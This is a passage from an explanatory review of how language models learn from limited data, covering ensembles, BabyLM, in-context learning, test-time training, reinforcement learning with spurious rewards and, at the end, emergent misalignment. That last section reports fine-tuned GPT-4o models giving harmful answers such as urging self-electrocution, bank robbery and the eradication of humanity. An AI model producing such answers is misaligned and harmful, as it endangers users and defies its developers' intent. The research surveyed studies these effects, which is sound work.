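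The usual explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text that don't help with other text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law. The penalty grows with the number of epochs and the size of the model. For an infinitely large model that repeats any data, the new formula gives an infinite loss, whereas the original gives the model's lowest possible loss, though neither formula is reliable at that size.

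### Stronger regularization and ensembles

Regularization methods can reduce overfitting by discouraging a model from fitting accidental details in its training data. The most common one in this work is weight decay, which continually shrinks the model's weights during training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that strong weight decay removed about 70% of the overfitting.

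Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Patel estimates that a person encounters about that much language by adulthood. For a standard baseline, they tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the model size but kept the usual weight decay. The best loss was 3.75. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

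Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. The models in such an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. Averaging may help because a single model tends to rely on one of several useful features, and different models learn different ones, an explanation Kim and colleagues take from earlier theory. As the number and size of the models both grow, the loss approaches an estimated limit of 3.17.

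The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that limit. Kim and colleagues got this figure by extrapolating first to infinitely many members and then to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble they actually trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each and a data multiplier of 3.75, compared with 2.09 for the best single model.

Repeating the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave fitted curves of loss against data with nearly the same exponent for all three recipes, between 0.23 and 0.24. The methods therefore seem to reduce the data needed by a constant factor rather than improve the exponent. If that holds at larger scales, a 100,000-fold gap in data efficiency would shrink to about 20,000-fold.

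Ensembles take a lot of compute to use, because every member has to process every input. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute with distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original. This model was one eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83% of the improvement.

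Baron and colleagues show that an apparent limit of the data was partly the result of poor training settings. With an earlier recipe that kept the settings fixed, their lowest loss on 100 million tokens was 3.35, and using more compute made it worse. They then fitted rules for increasing weight decay with model size and number of epochs, and allowed part of the compute to go to ensembles. The loss fell below 3.20 with ten times the compute and continued to improve.

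### The Slowrun contest

The research group Q Labs runs a public contest on this problem, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Three tracks limit the training time, and a fourth has almost no limit. The first entry, in February 2026, had a loss of 3.402 after 47 minutes of training on eight graphics chips. By 23 April, an ensemble trained for 68 hours on 32 chips had lowered the record on the unlimited track to 3.001.

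In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe a way to build such an ensemble with less computation. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate within one run and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, so they don't have to train every member from the beginning. The high rate moves the model away from its previous solution, and the low rate lets it settle on a new one. After the first few cycles, each copy also learns to match the predictions of the copy before it. They then use a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final average. With five such runs and 960 epochs in total, the loss fell to 2.987.

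Mandal and colleagues put the data multiplier at 12.9, but this depends heavily on the baseline. They compare their loss with a curve for nanochat, an open-source training program, which has a loss of 4.73 with 100 million tokens and needs about 1.29 billion to match their result. On the same curve, the contest's first entry already had a multiplier of about 3.9, and an ordinary ensemble that Mandal and colleagues trained for comparison reached 10. The new method's multiplier is about 1.3 times that of the ensemble.

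The curve is also nearly flat in this region. Loss falls by only 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so an improvement of 0.02 raises the multiplier by a whole point.

### Changing the prediction task or the text

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens that have been hidden throughout a text. Different tokens are hidden each time, so repeating the same text gives the model somewhat different prediction tasks.

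*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that autoregressive models do better at first, but diffusion models overtake them once the data has been repeated enough times. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total and varied how many of those tokens were unique. When few were unique, the diffusion models were more than three times as data-efficient as the autoregressive ones. With more than about 1.5 billion unique tokens, the diffusion models did not overtake the autoregressive ones during the experiment.

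*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces this gain mainly to token dropout, the random removal of parts of the input, and reports that autoregressive models do as well or better when they train with dropout and weight decay. The gain may therefore have little to do with diffusion. If so, it comes from reducing the same overfitting that Kim and colleagues reduced by other means, and one can't expect to multiply the two savings.

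Developers can also rewrite a small corpus to make a larger one. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) studies rephrased documents and ways of joining several versions into one long document. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) sets up a fair comparison for such methods by fixing the training run at 200 billion tokens and the original text at 10 billion, which the baseline repeats 20 times.

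If a model trained on trillions of tokens rephrases a small corpus, the synthetic text can contain facts and phrasing from the model's own training data. A student trained on this text would then appear to learn from less data than it really used. Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment avoids this problem because the ensemble that generated the text had trained on the same 200 million tokens as the student.

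The multipliers in the table have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The first multiplier is calculated from the value of repeated tokens in runs with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Method | Fixed data | Baseline | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five epochs (Chai and Xiong) | 0.1–1.4 billion tokens | One pass, same model size | About 3 |
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | Tuned repetition, usual weight decay | 2.09 achieved, 2.29 in the limit |
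| Ensembles with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | The same | 3.75 achieved, 5.17 in the limit |
| Copies saved during training (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | Nanochat | 12.9 |
| Diffusion (*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*) | Low end of 0.5–96 billion tokens | Autoregressive model | More than 3 |

### Learning from as much language as a child

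In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on amounts of text that a child might encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow up to 100 million words (Strict) and 10 million words (Strict-Small). At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 100 million words is about eight and a half years of experience, and 10 million is about ten months. Teams may train on the text at most ten times but may use as much compute as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

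The challenge ranks systems by their scores on tests such as BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that GPT-BERT won both tracks in 2024. GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next token and to restore hidden tokens. In 2025, the organizers ranked systems separately on language tasks and on how closely they resembled people. AMLM hard decay, which adjusts how it chooses the tokens to hide as training proceeds, won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track. Both systems train with hidden tokens, which fits the results with diffusion and token dropout, but the entries differ in too many other ways to prove that this is why they won.

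*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) had 18 teams in its final stage. BabyDragon-v4 came first overall and on the tests of Chinese characters, but other systems won on language understanding and on resemblance to human language processing. Which system learns best from little data therefore depends on the ability measured. Because every team had the same budget, the rankings do not give a data multiplier. They also don't show that any model learns as much as a child would from the same number of words.

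BabyLM has also tested whether models do better with more than text. Teams could train on images as well, or let a model learn by interacting with another model. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), none of the entries with images beat the organizers' baselines, and none of the interactive ones beat the models on the Strict track. For 2026, the organizers merged both options into the main tracks. These results do not support the idea that sensory data explain the human advantage, but they are only weak evidence against it, since current methods may make poor use of images.

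*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a child's actual experience by training a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months. The model learned to match frames with the words people were saying to the child at the time. When it had to choose which of four frames from the recordings matched a word, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On isolated photographs of objects from outside the recordings, it was right only about 35% of the time, so most of this ability did not carry over.

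Long and colleagues have since collected BabyView, a dataset with hundreds of hours of head-camera video from many children. Models trained on it improved with more video, but on tasks from other sources they still did worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially in vision.

### Lower loss and new tasks

Most of the data multipliers in this field are calculated from loss on held-out text from the same collection as the training text, so they are evidence only of what Chollet calls local generalization. The experiments do rule out the common alternative explanation that a model succeeded because of undisclosed prior data. A model trained from scratch on 100 million known tokens has seen no other data, and researchers can search the whole training set for copies of the test.

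Kim and colleagues, like Mandal and colleagues, also tested their models on ARC-Easy, PIQA and SciQ, three sets of multiple-choice questions about school science and everyday physics. Kim and colleagues looked at these only after choosing their methods, so they could not have tuned the methods to the questions. Their best ensemble did 9% better on average than their best model with ordinary regularization. This is some evidence that lower loss carries over to tasks the models were not trained on. But web text covers the same subjects, so these tasks differ from the training data mostly in form.

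In Mandal and colleagues' results, the differences between methods were small. Their largest ensemble averaged 66.0% and the ordinary ensemble averaged 64.4%, with a standard error of about one percentage point on each benchmark. On PIQA, the largest ensemble scored slightly below a smaller version of the same method, even though the smaller version had a higher loss.

Both groups ran these tests with *k* = 0, so the results don't measure learning from additional examples. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text and tested it with four or eight worked examples in each input. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion, and they report a 17.5-fold saving in data. Better settings may account for part of this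 saving, because the larger run used settings from earlier work, and reducing the batch size alone had raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The number of worked examples was also fixed for each benchmark, so there is no adaptation curve.

A direct test would give two learners with the same loss the same *k* examples of tasks from unrelated sources and compare their curves. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe with 750 million tokens should match the loss of their best trained ensemble with 200 million, so these two could serve as the learners. The ensemble might do worse on the new tasks because averaging removes errors that differ between its members, but all five members trained on the same text. If that text contains an accidental pattern that fails elsewhere, like the tint at the first four hospitals, they may all have learned to rely on it.

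## Adapting pretrained models with a few examples

Kim and colleagues put four or eight worked problems in each input. This is in-context learning, one of three common ways to give a pretrained language model additional examples. It changes only the model's internal activity, so its effect disappears once the examples are no longer in the input.

Fine-tuning stores what a model learns in its weights. Even a small dataset can change how the model behaves on matters that the examples don't cover. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weights and corrects each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 parameters instead of about 16.8 million.

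The third way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Here an example is a question with its final answer and no worked solution. The model writes a group of solutions, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. RLVR therefore depends on the model already solving the problem occasionally.

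### The same data in the input or in the weights

Early comparisons between in-context learning and fine-tuning often used models of different sizes. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same models and number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could generalize well to data outside their training domain. Two later studies used invented material to reduce the influence of prior data and reached different conclusions.

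Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning the model on them or by placing them in its input. They then tested it on what follows from those facts. For example, if femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon are less dangerous than femp. On an existing dataset of fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model learned to produce descriptions from names but scored near zero at producing names from descriptions. With the whole dataset in its input, the model was nearly perfect. Without fine-tuning or the dataset in its input, it scored close to chance, so it probably hadn't seen the answers before.

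In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on syllogisms and, by a smaller margin, on a set of 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the input, so in-context learning did better there with less text. In-context learning hardly helped with categories about which the articles stated only one fact. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning did better on some tests, including syllogisms.

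Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods by giving the model the documents in its input, asking it to write out inferences from them, and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset often did better than in-context learning. Everything in the inferences was already implicit in the documents, so the gain came from extra computation. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning stored the facts but left the model less able to use them.

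Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found an advantage for fine-tuning. They invented grammars that generate strings of symbols, such as digits, and gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 example strings. A model's score is the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a random new grammatical string than to a random string that one edit has made ungrammatical. Guessing gives 0.5.

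After fine-tuning on 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the input, the averages for the model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually scored higher than in-context learning at equal *k* and that its lead grew with *k*, although a few models did nearly as well in context. In-context learning was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols. For the same grammar, it did worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining.

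The two studies measured different things. A grammar consists of many small regularities, which a model can learn through repeated gradient steps. Reversing a stated fact takes one inference, which is easier when the fact is in the model's context. Scale matters too, since Ghosh and colleagues tested models of at most 13 billion parameters.

In another of their tests, the models learned one grammar and then had to judge strings from versions with one to five changed rules. The two methods did about equally well, and they did well only on the closest version. This is weak evidence about adaptation, because the examples contained no information about the changed rules. Ghosh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning gave better out-of-domain results on MNLI, a natural-language dataset that Mosbach and colleagues had used, but they saw signs that the dataset was contaminated.

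### Test-time training

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) combined in-context learning with temporary fine-tuning and tested the combination on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that Chollet designed.

1. It hides one pair and treats the other three as the examples for it. Doing this for each pair gives four small practice tasks, and changing the order of the examples gives more.
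2. It applies reversible transformations, such as rotating the grids or swapping colours, to whole practice tasks. This yields up to 250 practice tasks per puzzle.
3. It trains a LoRA correction on these tasks. The loss counts errors on the hidden pair's output and on the outputs of the other examples.
4. The adapted model answers several transformed versions of the real question. The method reverses the transformations and takes a vote in two rounds, first within each kind of transformation and then among the leading answers. The two winners are the model's two permitted attempts.
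5. The next puzzle starts from the original weights with a new correction.

In a test on 80 puzzles, a model with 1 billion parameters solved about six times as many with test-time training as without it. The paper gives the scores as 5% and 29%, but its counts of how many fewer puzzles the model solved when parts of the method were changed imply that 29 is the number solved, or 36%. The model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the transformations, 38% fewer when it trained on separate input-output pairs instead of small practice tasks, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one correction.

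The method raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public evaluation set. Applying it to a stronger model from another group, BARC, gave 53.0%, and adding BARC's program search gave about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the comparison table by Akyürek and colleagues already lists 82.8% for OpenAI's o3.

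Akyürek and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on synthetic puzzles before using the four or so example pairs, and they chose the transformations because they knew that ARC's rules usually still hold after rotation and recolouring. In Chollet's terms, the developers had prepared for this type of task. The combined system scored 47.5% on puzzles that the organizers keep hidden. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data than the public ones do, but they also acknowledge that the public puzzles may have been in the prior data and that they tuned their settings on 80 of them.

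A test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language tasks such as closing brackets and ordering adjectives, used no transformations or preparatory fine-tuning. The model scored 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten in its input, and 57.8% when it also trained on those ten. Training on the ten as separate pairs gave 51.5%, so most of the benefit came from training the model to use examples. The gains varied by task, and accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

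*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a later method in which a model writes its own "self-edits", consisting of training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. The model is fine-tuned on a self-edit and then tested, and reinforcement learning trains it to write the kinds of self-edit that led to better results. In the main test, the model reads a passage, trains on notes it has written about it, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the notes were more useful than ones written by the larger model GPT-4.1. Like MAML, SEAL trains in two nested loops, so the 47.0% also depends on all the passages used in the outer loop.

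*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continues this work with the model Qwen3-8B. It defines self-edits to include any code a system uses to change itself, including its harness, but in practice both studies limit them to training data and settings. Comparisons among such methods also need equal training budgets, because *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) argues, from a controlled study of the systems VARC and TRM, that the amounts of pretraining and test-time training both affect the result.

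### One problem or a thousand

Some striking claims about data efficiency come from mathematics. *LIMR* (2025) used reinforcement learning on 1,389 problems selected from a set of 8,523 and matched or exceeded the results of training on the full set. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a single problem to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model specialized for mathematics. The model's score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

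Another problem that worked about as well asks for the wind speed that would exert a given pressure on a sail. The model could nearly solve it before training. In 128 attempts, it usually got every step before the final cube root right, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7. That is correct to one decimal place, although the dataset's answer was 12.8.

Although *k* was 1, the best result with the sail problem took about 1.9 million attempts, over 1,860 training steps of 1,024 attempts each. Accuracy on unseen problems kept rising long after the model had mastered the one it was training on. Wang and colleagues also chose their problems by first training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied. But most of the problems they tried individually gave a gain of roughly 30 points, so the choice was not critical.

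Wang and colleagues' controls show that little of this depended on the problem's content. The table gives results for the sail problem with different training signals. It uses the best checkpoint for each benchmark, which makes the trained scores slightly too high.

| Training signal | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Dataset's answer, 12.8 | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Wrong answer, 4 | 57.0% | 9.2% |
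| Absurd answer, 929725 | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| No reward, only a term favouring varied output | 63.4% | 8.8% |

On MATH500, the term that makes the model's output more varied accounts for 27.4 of the 38.8 points gained, although it uses no information about which answers are right. The absurd answer had a similar effect, presumably because the model almost never produced it and so received almost no reward. The wrong answer 4 did more harm because the model could produce it. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 questions, most of the gain required the reward, but the difference between 8.8% and 17.5% is fewer than three questions.

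Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain, both with one problem and with the full dataset, came from correcting the form of the answers. In one example, the untrained model repeated the question, followed by the word "Highlight" over and over, and never gave a final answer. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less from the sail problem, going from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%.

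*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach to other sciences. It reports that a single mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a single problem written to combine several subjects improved them more. A mathematics problem contains little chemistry, so the model's knowledge of chemistry must have come from its earlier training data.

Small sets of full solutions give the model more to learn from. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, each with its reasoning written out. The model solved 50% of AIME 2024. Adding the word "Wait" when it would have stopped made it reason for longer and raised this to 57% without further examples. *LIMO* (2025) also argues that training on less data can produce better reasoning.

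*Continually self-improving AI* interprets Muennighoff and colleagues' result as evidence that the ability to reason was already in the pretrained weights. This is plausible for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, but a thousand detailed solutions could also teach the model something new. A control trained on solutions with the same style of reasoning but incorrect content would help separate these explanations.

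### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning does have such a control. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its gain on the same benchmark, MATH-500. Correct rewards added 29.1 percentage points, and training on a single correctly labelled problem added 26.0. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1, random rewards 21.4, and rewarding only the required answer format 13.8. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from another developer, improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

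A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain can't come from new mathematical knowledge. It is harder to explain why the score rose at all, since random rewards should push the model towards right and wrong solutions equally often. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit on an increase is 20%. An update then stops pushing up a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore makes random rewards favour what the model already tends to do.

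One such tendency in Qwen was to write code while working out an answer, which was associated with higher accuracy. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of solutions using code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected contamination instead. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly, but none from AIME 2025 or from LiveMathBench, a test released after the model. This is strong evidence that Qwen's earlier training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

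The evidence that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500 is weaker. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, with five or ten steps of calculation in their examples. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that mathematical ability alone can't explain the gains on MATH-500. But long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty, and Qwen's habit of writing code may help less with it. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a better control.

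*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination explanation, arguing that spurious rewards shift the model towards retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings, including experiments in which random rewards made models worse. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes a third explanation, that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Researchers who favor this explanation say the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they found gains in other model families too. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

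*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, and one gained more on average than the other. The same number of good solutions happened to receive a reward in both cases, so that number can't explain the difference. Training on entirely random tokens as inputs gave little improvement, so the gain also seems to depend on cues about the task.

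The size of these gains depends on the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only returned it to the level it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the same model with a few examples in its prompt, which is easy to try.

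### Eliciting a skill or teaching one

Training elicits a skill when it gets a model to use an ability it already had, and teaches one when it supplies something the model lacked and needed for the task. If a tumour classifier only has to learn which word to answer with, training elicits the skill, and two examples might be enough. If the fifth hospital has its own definition of a tumour, the model has to learn that definition from the examples. Accuracy can rise by the same amount in both cases.

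The line between new and existing abilities isn't always sharp, because a model can build new abilities from old ones by practising. Wu and colleagues compared the share of the new arithmetic problems that the trained model solved with the share that the original model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The model trained with correct rewards solved more, so training did more than make it choose its good answers more often. However, the original model might also have solved more problems if it had been given more attempts.

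A test of whether examples teach a model something new should therefore use rules, facts or languages invented after the model's training ended. With no examples, the model should score no better than chance. One group of runs receives *k* real examples, and a control group receives *k* examples in the same format that follow a different invented rule. If accuracy were 5% with no examples, 25% after 20 control examples and 80% after 20 real ones, then 20 points of the gain would come from the format and from the model working out the kind of task, and the other 55 would depend on the content of the real examples. Plotting accuracy against *k* for both groups, in several model families, would show whether accuracy rises as the examples supply more information. Wang and colleagues' runs with wrong answers or no reward are controls of this kind, but they were tested on MATH500, which is not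 new material.

A model may recognize the structure of a familiar task even when its parts have new names. Lampinen and colleagues tried to avoid this with "derivatoids", an invented procedure that resembles finding a derivative in calculus but follows different rules. For example, 64^x becomes x^64, and "sin" becomes "meep". They trained on some combinations of expressions and tested on others. In-context learning scored higher than fine-tuning when *k* was small, but its score stayed nearly flat as *k* grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The score measures how much of the output text matches the correct answer, so a model can get partial credit by copying the general form.

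A wholly invented rule can also resemble something in the prior data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) searched large text collections for passages that might have revealed the rules of its invented languages. Two of the matches concerned padding in embroidery patterns and email links on web pages, and neither would have helped. *LastWords* (2026) takes its rules from how real languages form number names. It invents six languages that share a vocabulary but have different rules, such as whether the units come before the tens. The prompt gives the names of about 45 numbers, including 1 to 30, and the model has to work out others, such as 2022. Prior data can therefore help the model with what kinds of rules to expect, but not with which rule a given language uses.

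A model may answer a question about new material correctly by copying the pattern of a closely similar example, without having worked out the rule. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) therefore uses made-up words in a task where copying a similar example and combining information from several examples lead to different answers.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied the internal workings of three families of language models as they learned abstract rules from examples. She traced a three-stage mechanism that abstracts a pattern, extends it and retrieves the right token. Parts of it contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. When she copied internal activity from runs with more examples into runs with fewer, accuracy rose from 1% to 56% in runs with no examples and from 17% to 88% in runs with one. Wessel concludes that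 the mechanism is in the weights before the model sees any examples. The copied activity probably also carried information about the particular rule, so the model may still have learned from the examples which rule to follow, using a general ability it already had.

The strictest control is a model that has never seen human language. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model only on artificial sequences, then gave it real text in its input while keeping its weights fixed. Its loss started at eight bits per byte, the same as guessing at random among all 256 possible bytes. After a million bytes of text, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte in six languages. This improvement can't come from leaked text or prior knowledge of those languages. A million bytes of English is about 170,000 words, or about 85 hours of language at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour.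 The model therefore learned from far less text than pretraining usually requires, but from much more than a few examples.

The same model also learned to compare three-digit numbers from 8,192 examples. It could then name the larger of a new pair 97% of the time when one number was twice the other, but only 68% of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15. A person who knows how digits work would find both comparisons easy, so the model had apparently learned a rough sense of size instead of the rule for comparing digits.

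## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Training can generalize too little, as it did with the number comparisons, or too far. When it generalizes too far, examples on one narrow subject change a model's answers on many others in ways nobody intended. A broad effect is therefore not progress in itself, because training can also make a model worse at many tasks.

### Harmful answers after training on code

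Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025, in work that *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the users had not asked for and were not warned about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, or called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, "misalignment" meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

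*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two control datasets that were also used to train models. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect in the original tests, which suggests that flawed code is not enough by itself and that the hidden harm to the user matters too.

The rate of harmful answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold meant to exclude nonsense.

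Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. The effect was slightly stronger for subtly wrong answers. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

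### Explanations

Advice about cars doesn't teach a model what a Ponzi scheme is, so the fine-tuning must have led the model to use knowledge from pretraining in answers where it didn't belong. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare its features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

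They propose that a model learns many types of character from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. The character also has opinions about crime and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and retrieved recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

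Another explanation is that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one, as Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026. For a pretrained model, "give bad answers" may be a shorter rule than "give bad answers about code and good ones about everything else". Both rules fit the training data, which contain only questions about code. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer.

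Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of the fine-tuning prompts, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were merely instructed to play an evil character showed no such decline. The correlation would probably be weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model.

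The form of the data also affected how much misalignment it caused. Bad medical advice caused less when it was rewritten as code with the same content. Across the models and datasets Li and colleagues tested, the code versions caused on average about half as much misalignment as the versions written as advice or conversation. The direction of internal change in a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the direction in a model trained on medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even increased its misalignment.

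These findings are evidence against a single mechanism that works the same way everywhere. Characters learned in pretraining could still determine what the harmful answers are like, with similarity to the training data determining where they appear.

### Reversing the effect, or hiding it

Misalignment seemed about as easy to remove as to produce. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After roughly 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although code and health have little in common. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment without fully undoing the training on insecure code.

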